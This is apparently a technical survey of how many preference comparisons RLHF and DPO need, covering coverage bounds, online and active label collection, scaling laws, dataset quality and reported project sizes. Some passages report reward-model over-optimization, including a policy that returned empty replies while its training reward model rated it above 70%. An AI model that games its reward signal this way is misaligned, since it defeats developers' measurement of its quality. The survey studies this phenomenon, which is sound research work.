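*Coverage* is how well the compared answers represent those a good policy would give. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure it with a number *C*. In every direction of feature space, the target policy's answers vary at most *C* times as much as the starting model's, so a large *C* means poor coverage. Because *C* depends on features, it can be smaller than the rarity of a particular answer suggests. For example, a model that never admits ignorance about organs may admit it about house prices, and those admissions lower *C* if both kinds have similar features.

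They prove a lower bound for any method that learns only from pairs drawn from the starting model. In the worst case, the number of comparisons must be at least of order

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the error in the logarithm of the odds with which the policy chooses between answers. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the whole cost of learning. In the two-answer example, estimating the lead to within about 0.1 takes around 480 comparisons between an admission and a bluff. The starting model produces about two such pairs per million, so the developer would need about 240 million comparisons.

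In their worst case, *C* grows as *e*<sup>*R*</sup>, where *R* limits how far the log-odds must move. For the KL-penalized objective, *R* is roughly the range of the scores divided by β. A range of 0.85 gives a *C* of about 4,800 at β = 0.1 and 23 million at β = 0.05. Kim and colleagues also cite an exponential result from Xie and colleagues as a reason learning cannot begin until there are about *C* comparisons. That result applies to DPO, whether the pairs are fixed or newly drawn, but a method that looks for unfamiliar answers can avoid this limit.

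The range of the scores therefore affects these bounds in two ways. Large leads make labels nearly unanimous, which loosens the bounds by a factor exponential in the range. A weak KL penalty also lets the best policy move far from the starting model, which loosens them by a factor exponential in the range divided by β. Only the second factor is a serious concern for the small leads in the 16-way example.

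### Drawing new pairs during training

With online collection, the developer trains on one batch of comparisons, draws the next batch from the improved policy, and repeats. Kim and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. In the two-answer example, a policy that admits ignorance 96% of the time produces one answer of each kind in 8% of its pairs, so collecting the 480 useful comparisons takes about 6,000 draws instead of 240 million.

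Under their theorem, each batch must be at least as large as both *C* and *R*²/ε², up to constants, and the number of rounds grows as ln(*R*/ε). With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 7 and ε = 0.1, collecting pairs only from the starting model would require 100,000 comparisons, while online collection needs about four rounds of 4,900, or roughly 20,000 in total. The first batch must still be large enough for the starting model to produce some of the better answers, so online collection does not help with a model that admits ignorance once in a million replies.

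The result assumes that labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, that such a policy can reach the target, and that the target policy's answers vary in every direction of feature space. The constants are also large. One factor in the proof is about 2,800 even when scores have a range of 1. The theorem is more useful as evidence that online collection works better when coverage is poor than as a guide to batch sizes. Google DeepMind's experiment with online feedback, described in a later section, is a more practical test.

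A method that explores answers nobody has judged can do better when the best answer is rare. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers the starting model tends to give. This pushes the policy toward unfamiliar answers until they are labeled worse. The number of comparisons then depends on *coverability*, the coverage that the best possible mix of answers could provide. For two answers, an even mix keeps coverability at 2 or below, however rarely the starting model gives one of them.

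The guarantee requires that the policies under consideration include the best one. It also contains a factor that grows as *e* to the power of four times the score range, which is about 160,000 for a range of 3. The training problem becomes harder to solve as β gets smaller, and exploration matters most when β is small.

Part of the trouble with large score ranges comes from comparing answers with uninformative opponents. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers that score 0, 8 and 10, where the starting model nearly always gives the worst one. If every new answer is compared with one from the starting model, the two good answers win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, and it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 88% of the time.

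Drawing both answers from an exploring policy can fail too. In another of their examples, the starting model gives three answers equally often, so coverage is good. But there is at least a 16% chance that the first comparison omits the best answer and the method keeps comparing the other two for a number of rounds exponential in the score range divided by β.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the comparison answer improves along with the policy. They prove that the total loss then grows only polynomially with the score range and the other parameters. The proof covers a finite list of answers without prompts, so it does not show that the method works when a preference has to carry over to new prompts.

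### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty also changes how quickly the loss falls once coverage is adequate. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. A small error in the scores can reverse the order of two answers with similar scores, and the loss is then about as large as the error. Since the error shrinks as 1/√*n*, reaching a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

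With the penalty, the best policy is a mixture of answers that changes smoothly with the scores. The learned policy falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly β times the KL divergence between it and the best policy, and for small errors this loss grows as the square of the error. Suppose the starting model admits ignorance 10% of the time, the true lead is 0.85 and β is 0.5. Overestimating the lead by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0024, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives 0.0098, about four times as much. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is therefore proportional to 1/ε. For a loss of 0.01, that is 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

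*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate for fixed data that cover the best policy's answers. The rate is consistent with the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which measures error in log-odds, because the loss grows as the square of that error. For online collection, Wu and colleagues show that the total loss over *T* comparisons grows as ln *T* instead of √*T*, or about 9 instead of 100 at *T* = 10,000, before constants. The results also hold for preferences that contain cycles, if the goal is a policy that no rival beats on average after the penalty.

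Their method fits the labels and uses the best policy for that fit unchanged. It needs neither pessimism nor a search for unfamiliar answers, because the penalty prevents any candidate policy from reducing an answer's probability to zero. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer's probability can change by at most a factor of *e*<sup>1/β</sup> in either direction.

The same factor appears in their online bound. It is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05, so the bound guarantees little when the penalty is as weak as in InstructGPT. The proof also assumes a finite set of candidate preference models that includes the true one. The method approaches the policy that scores best after the penalty, which may not behave as the developer wants. In the example with β = 0.5, that policy still bluffs 62% of the time.

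### The bounds side by side

| Target, and what ε measures | Comparisons needed, before constants | What drives the number | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for pairs like those in the data; error in the lead (Zhu and colleagues) | *d*/ε² | Effective dimension and range of the scores | The number of features, but not how many the preference uses |
| Right order on other pairs (Pukdee and colleagues) | Proportional to 1/(margin⁴ × connectivity²) | Margin and connectivity | Connectivity for simple reward models; margin only for pairs with many repeated labels |
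| Policy from fixed data; error in log-odds (Kim and colleagues) | At least *C*/ε² | Coverage by the starting model | No, because it depends on the target policy |
| Policy from new pairs in each round; error in log-odds (Kim and colleagues) | The larger of *C* and *R*²/ε², times ln(*R*/ε) | Coverage at the start | Not in advance, though the developer can check whether good answers appear in the first batch |
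| Policy with deliberate exploration; loss (Xie and colleagues) | Coverability/ε², times a factor exponential in the score range | Coverability and range of the scores | Not for open-ended text |
| KL-penalized policy from fixed data; loss (Wu and colleagues) | Proportional to 1/ε | Strength of the penalty and coverage of the best policy's answers | The developer chooses the penalty but cannot measure the coverage |

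## How much behavior improves with more comparisons in practice

The theoretical bounds depend on quantities that a developer can rarely measure, such as coverage. A developer can measure the effect of additional comparisons more directly by training on a small set, repeating with larger sets, and checking how much the answers improve. Most experiments of this kind measure general answer quality, so they give only indirect evidence about a single behavior such as admitting ignorance.

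### The most that a set of comparisons can gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can produce. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers suits any given prompt. If the tuned policy stays within a KL budget *K* of the starting policy, its average reward can exceed the starting policy's by at most

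$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines a limit from the labels with a limit from the KL budget. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and about 2*pM* of them suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean, which grows slowly because very good answers are very rare. Always giving the best of *N* answers produces a KL divergence of about ln *N*, so a budget of *K* allows a choice among roughly *e*<sup>*K*</sup> answers.

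Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can achieve this rate of growth by taking √(2*M*) answers, comparing every pair once and ranking the answers by number of wins. This also works with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, because each answer appears in many comparisons. They advise setting *K* near ln(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

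When the labels are the tighter limit, the gain grows roughly as √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln *M*, which multiplies the gain by about 1.4.

### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers to compare pairs of answers that a smaller language model had written to real users' prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, selected the answer that the trained reward model scored highest among *N* of them, and recorded the 70-billion-parameter model's score for that answer. The gain for each training set is the average improvement at the best value of *N*.

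For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the curve *a* + *b*√(ln *M*) fitted the gains with an *R*² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve in ln *M* reached 0.990, one in √*M* reached 0.803, and a straight line in *M* reached 0.571. The gains also grew slowly when the researchers reweighted the answers by their scores, as an ideal KL-penalized policy would, instead of picking the top one.

The pattern also held with noisy labels. In those runs, 66.4% of the labels matched the judge's real preference, slightly fewer than in the 70% example. The fits were a little looser, with an *R*² between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller models.

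The evidence for √(ln *M*) over ln *M* is weak. Over this range of *M*, the two are almost linearly related (*R*² is about 0.998), so only very clean data could separate them. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, statistical tests could not distinguish the two curves, and ln *M* fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. The tests did favor √(ln *M*) for the two larger models with clean labels. The gain clearly grows far more slowly than √*M*. The factor of 1.4 ignores the fitted constant *a*, so the real increase is larger if *a* is negative.

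A second problem is that the number of prompts and the length of training grew along with *M*. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest reward model received one update and the largest received 500. The curve therefore measures the combined effect of more labels, more varied prompts and longer training. A developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on two prompts could not count on the same result.

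The judge was also a single model that judged consistently, whereas people disagree. The researchers selected among existing answers without training a policy. They suggest testing human preferences and policy training next.

The theory differs most from the 16-way example in assuming an endless supply of better answers. If the 16 ways have independent, normally distributed rewards, the best one lies on average 1.77σ above the mean. Once there are enough labels to identify it, more comparisons can't raise the gain, although they may still help the model recognize when to use it. A narrow behavior should therefore level off instead of improving slowly without end, as open-ended quality does.

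### Accurate scores and better answers

This slow growth in gain is compatible with the earlier bounds, which concern the accuracy of the scores. Under those bounds, the error shrinks as 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many comparisons make the scores ten times as accurate. The construction with √(2*M*) answers allows both slow growth in gain and this faster improvement in accuracy.

| Comparisons | Answers compared | Comparisons per answer | Average reward of the best answer |
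|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 99 | 2.5σ above the mean |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 3.2σ above the mean |

The extra labels cut the random error in each answer's win rate by a factor of 3.2, but the best answer improves by only 29%. Once the scores are accurate, the policy can improve further only by finding better answers, which become increasingly rare.

### Over-optimization when labels are few

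With too few comparisons, a policy can get worse as it is optimized for a higher score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using an earlier version of the same design. A reward model with 6 billion parameters acted as the judge and supplied up to 90,000 noiseless comparisons to train a second reward model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the second model kept rising, while its score from the judge rose and then fell.

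They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fitted the judge's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. When the policy picks the best of *n* answers, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls.

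More comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimization. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues later set out to find one.

One part of over-optimization follows directly from noisy scores. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both have a mean of zero and a normal distribution. An answer with a score of *s* then has an expected true reward of

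$$s\cdot\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward}+\text{variance of error}}$$

If the error in a reward model's scores has the same variance as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. With four times as many comparisons, the variance of the error falls to about a quarter, and the same score is worth 3.2. This kind of error makes high scores too high, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to answers unlike any in training. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

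Training their reward models four times on the same comparisons did not improve the judge's score, while four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, and larger models did not pass this threshold much earlier than smaller ones. The researchers note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup. The later curve from Aouad and colleagues starts at 600 comparisons and shows no sign of a threshold.

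Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as the true score when evaluating DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit those results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

Collecting fresh labels during training should help. If the developer trains a new reward model at each of *k* equal steps, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their fitted curves but did not test it. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from one round to the next.

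### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more comparisons by drawing on votes that people had already cast. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked their performance on 12 test sets.

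| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: well-written answers that are wrong, irrelevant or incomplete | Improved with more data | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics and code | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved throughout |
| Subjective: choices made by chatbot users, trained labelers or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

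Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the longer-answer pairs stayed about the same. The model learned to favor longer answers first, and most of the 15 million pairs went toward learning the exceptions. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favor longer answers, so the reward model's preferences matched theirs less once it relied less on length.

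That explanation is incomplete. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement, and they leave open why.

The best amount of data also depended on the measure. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among 256 answers to each prompt, its choices did best on the Alpaca Eval benchmark after 0.6 million training pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard until 10 million. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, which are instructed to favor concise answers in Arena Hard and asked only which answer people would prefer in Alpaca Eval.

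A confident bluff about the church organ resembles the adversarial tests, because it reads well but is wrong. Choosing between two polite admissions of ignorance is more like the subjective tests. If the pattern holds here, general preference data could help a model reject bluffs but would hardly help it choose a tone. However, none of the 12 test sets measures this behavior directly.

### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

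In most experiments, adding new prompts to a dataset helps more than adding pairs for the prompts already there.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, shows that performance after DPO improved as the number of different prompts grew. The developers also took a dataset with 64,000 prompts and four answers per prompt, and raised the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 by pairing the answers in more ways. Average performance hardly changed, and scores fell slightly on three tests.

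*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in reward models for mathematics, using 11,000 problems with up to 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, more problems with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse. The labels recorded whether each solution was right or wrong, so the result may not carry over exactly to comparisons.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a very small experiment on writing sonnets, in which 97 pairs produced a slight improvement and 325 pairs that shared 65 prompts produced none. The difference was too small to be strong evidence on its own.

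Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, which is the more effective way according to these results, but the gain still grew slowly. A developer who only adds pairs for existing prompts would probably see a smaller gain.

Judging more answers to each prompt may not help either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a reward model score between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, then trained on only the best and worst. Raising the number from 5 to 200 did not reliably improve the result and sometimes made it worse. With many answers to choose from, the worst is so bad that the model can easily tell it from the best, and training on such pairs seems to cause overfitting. Results improved when the researchers instead paired the best answer with one scoring about two standard deviations below the mean. For one model, this raised the win rate by about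 three percentage points, to 48%. Pairs of nearly equal quality gave a win rate of only 35%.

Adding prompts to the reinforcement learning stage requires no new comparisons, because that stage uses the reward model's scores. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for it and found that performance on most reasoning tasks rose quickly at first and then leveled off, although the reward kept rising. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that performance fell when they increased the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%.

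### Ten thousand good pairs against 140,000

The relevance of a dataset can matter more than its size. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four public datasets. On a general benchmark, a model trained on 10,000 pairs from the safety dataset SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The advantage apparently came from the benchmark's safety tasks, where SafeRLHF models were ahead at every sample size. HH-RLHF models were ahead on reasoning.

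More data from a source raised accuracy on new pairs from that source. Doubling the SafeRLHF sample raised it by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, the largest gain among the four sources. Larger samples often didn't improve results on the general benchmark and sometimes made them worse.

Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison with newer models. The team trained reward models on three datasets, starting from either an ordinary language model or one already trained on the Stack Exchange votes. The accuracy figures show how often the reward models correctly predicted the choices of real chatbot users, after adjusting for style.

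| Training data | Approximate number of pairs | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | After Stack Exchange votes | Accuracy, 72 billion | After Stack Exchange votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which trained people labeled carefully, did as well as 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The largest dataset had a hundred times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but did only about three percentage points better. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the table can't separate the two effects.

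The source of the comparisons also mattered when their number was fixed. With 800,000 pairs each, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted users' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did as well as one trained on pairs from all its boards.

When Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed 30% of the labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their earlier accuracy. The low end of that range can be close to guessing, which already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right about 55% of the time.

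As the researchers reversed more labels, the predicted win rates also moved toward 50%, which accuracy doesn't measure when the predicted winner stays the same. In the 16-way example, reversing 30% of the labels would turn a 70% win rate into 58%. The labels would still reveal the correct order, but about six times as many would be needed. The apparent lead would drop from 0.85 to 0.32. With a KL penalty of 1, a model that starts out admitting ignorance 10% of the time would then rise to only 13%, instead of 21%.

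Researchers disagree about what makes a pair good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and that a large contrast between the two answers helps mainly because the chosen answer is usually better when the contrast is large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, treats the contrast as more important. It reports that training the model to imitate answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse, but training it to prefer those same answers over a tiny model's answers improved it. The chosen answers were the same in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the improvement. But the model had already learned nearly all it could from imitation, and a less trained model may depend more on the quality of the chosen answers.

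### How many comparisons real projects used

Published comparison counts range from under a thousand to tens of millions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. Early text projects used tens of thousands. Shen, Sharma and Qin report 64,000 for OpenAI's work on summaries and 16,000 for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of web searches. They report 2.9 million for Meta's Llama 2, whose reward model was still improving with that many comparisons.

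In recent open projects, models do much of the labeling. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how people and language models together sorted 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. On average over seven benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this collection beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

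| Project | Comparisons | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip (2017) | about 900 | People |
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | 64,000 | People |
| WebGPT (2021) | 16,000 | People |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.9 million | Mostly people |
| *Tulu 3*, 8 billion parameters | 271,409 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| *Tulu 3*, 70 billion parameters | 334,302 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | 200,000 | Larger model preferred to smaller one |
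| *Olmo 3*, chat version | 259,922 | The same rule, plus a GPT judge |
| *WorldPM* | 15 million | Votes on Stack Exchange |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million | People and language models |

These numbers show what developers used, which may be more or less than they needed. They are also hard to compare because the projects trained different models in different ways. No systematic comparison of public DPO datasets existed before *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested five of them under the same training conditions.

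Preference tuning on a dataset of this size raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 from 21.8% to 43.3% on a version of Alpaca Eval that corrects for length. The developers treated the size of the dataset as a setting to adjust, because stopping early often gave a better model than using every available pair.

The totals also cover many behaviors at once. The 259,922 prompts for the chat version include mathematics, code, science and translation. Only 2,203 of them come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, such as unanswerable questions. The reasoning version used 927 prompts from CoCoNot.

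## Saving labels by choosing which answers to compare

Adding comparisons improves a language model slowly, so a developer may gain more by choosing the comparisons better. The adaptive methods described earlier work on a fixed list of options, but a language model writes new answers to every prompt and changes during training, so the same pair rarely comes up twice. The learner therefore has to use similar answers to predict how useful a label would be.

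### Estimating which label would be informative

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested such a method at Google DeepMind on a version of the Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 small networks predict the outcome of all 120 possible comparisons.
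3. The method requests one label per prompt, for the pair on which the 100 predicted win rates vary most.
4. The 64 new labels update the reward model, and its new scores update the policy.

The main body of the reward model produces a numerical summary of the prompt and answer, which all 100 networks take as input. Each network adds the outputs of two parts, one that training adjusts and one that keeps its random starting weights. The random parts make the networks disagree at first, and training brings their predictions closer together on answers like those already labeled. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the size of the model.

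Disagreement between the networks is different from noise in the labels. If all 100 networks predict a 50% win rate, the pair is probably a real tie, and another label would add little information. If half of them predict 20% and half predict 80%, the average is still 50%, but a few labels would show which half is closer to the true rate.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery is negative or positive. Among 16 answers, the predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.", and a label for that pair shows which reading is better. In the church organ example, two wordings of "I don't know" would be a poor pair to label because they also mean the same thing, while "I don't know" and an invented name would be a good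 pair.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

The researchers compared this method, which they call information-directed exploration, with three others. All four started from the same SFT model.

| Method | Source of the compared answers | Choice of pair | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | Random | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start |
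| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random pair from 16 answers | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Pair from 16 answers with the most varied predictions | Every 64 labels |

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The comparison was based on how often each policy's answers beat the SFT model's on 1,000 new prompts.

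Updating the policy this often caused its performance to collapse after an initial rise. The training signal for an answer is its predicted win rate against the other answer in the pair, minus one half. An answer with a predicted win rate of 70% gets a signal of 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

### Separating fresh answers from chosen pairs

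The tenfold saving comes from both drawing answers from the current policy and choosing which pairs to compare, and Asghari and colleagues give only the combined figure. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, notes that online and periodic RLHF improved on offline RLHF but did not match the full method.

The difference between online RLHF and information-directed exploration isolates the effect of choosing pairs fairly well, because the two train the policy in much the same way. The difference between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret, because the online version also has the added constant and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, while the offline version uses random pairs. Periodic RLHF doesn't help separate these effects at 20,000 labels, because its first update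 comes after 25,600.

Suppose the policy admits ignorance 10% of the time and bluffs otherwise. A random pair contains one answer of each kind 18% of the time. A set of 16 answers contains both kinds 81% of the time, so a method that always finds a mixed pair when there is one gets 4.5 times as many useful labels. The advantage grows as admissions get rarer, but with 16 answers it never exceeds eightfold. Fresh answers also help, because they contain more admissions as the policy improves. Once half the answers are admissions, half of all random pairs are mixed, and choosing pairs can at most double the number of useful labels.

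An earlier experiment, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of choosing pairs. It kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model, so fresher answers cannot explain the saving in labels. The language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the method chose two to compare. The best rule, *double Thompson sampling*, picks two networks at random from an ensemble of ten and compares the answers they score highest. It matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many.

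Choosing the pair with the most varied predictions worked well early in that experiment but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using labels on answers already known to be poor. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless use this rule, without comparing it to double Thompson sampling. It may work better in their experiment because the policy improves and produces fewer poor answers.

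### Simulated labels and an extrapolated curve

In both experiments, Asghari and colleagues used a reward model instead of people to label answers. Google had trained this reward model on human choices, and it was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. It scores both answers and picks the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The labels therefore follow exactly the model that the learner assumes, without the cycles or groups of users with opposite preferences that real data may contain. The amount of noise was probably realistic, at least in the 2024 experiment. There, the reward model gave the same label twice about 62% of the time, which corresponds to a 74% chance of picking the better answer.

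The simulator also graded the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would appear to improve. In an extreme example from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one model ended up returning empty replies to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model used in training was above 70%. The answers that Asghari and colleagues print show no such collapse, and one correctly solves a mathematics problem that the offline policy got wrong. But a few printed examples are weak evidence, and human graders would be a better test.

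The paper also projects that one million labels would be worth a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. This comes from fitting the following curve to each method's win rate:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If two methods have exponents *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, the saving from the first grows as *n*<sup>*b*<sub>1</sub>/*b*<sub>2</sub> − 1</sup>. For a saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, *b*<sub>1</sub>/*b*<sub>2</sub> must be about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million would be about 230-fold.

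The tenfold saving was measured with simulated labels, but the thousandfold saving depends on the offline curve keeping its shape well beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, and the curve extends 5,000 times past that. The formula lets the win rate keep rising toward 100%, whereas in the 2024 experiment every method's win rate seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Both savings figures come from a single 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might start with better answers and have less to gain.

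### Studies that found little or no saving

Asghari and colleagues write that earlier active methods cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. Their estimate omits the tenfold saving that several of the same researchers reported in 2024, as well as studies that found no saving.

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their method picked the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers whose DPO scores differed most. The random baseline also used fresh answers, so the test measured only the effect of selection. With a strong reward model as the judge, one small model won 61.5% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts with active selection and 60.9% with random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it won 66.4% with active selection and 85.1%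 with random pairs.

Active selection did prevent some training failures. Under one judge, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, mainly because some runs collapsed, while it lost nothing with active selection. But each round of active selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which did not use an ensemble, so their result doesn't refute Google DeepMind's.

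Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on real human comparisons of summaries, repeatedly drawing 16 existing pairs and choosing the one that seemed most informative. After 4,096 labels, none of their three selection rules had clearly beaten random choice. In a separate test with artificial labels, the ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its actual error (at most 0.36).

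Gleave and Irving suspect that their networks were too similar because all began as copies of one pretrained model. Asghari and colleagues' networks also share a pretrained model, but their fixed random parts should make them more varied. Gleave and Irving could choose only among existing pairs, so their experiment may underestimate the benefit of active selection. An ensemble worked better for Christiano and colleagues in 2017, improving efficiency on about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

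Disagreement between labelers may be another obstacle. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried several algorithms on crowdsourced labels for simulated control tasks. The algorithms had trouble fitting the labels, probably because different labelers wanted different things. The paper's own method assumes a single labeler.

### A good pair for one purpose can be a poor one for another

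In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the best selection rule depends on whether the labels will be used to train a policy or a reward model. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and another language model judged them. The researchers then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on these pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

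| Pair selected for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible lead | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Larger model's answer preferred to smaller model's, with no judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

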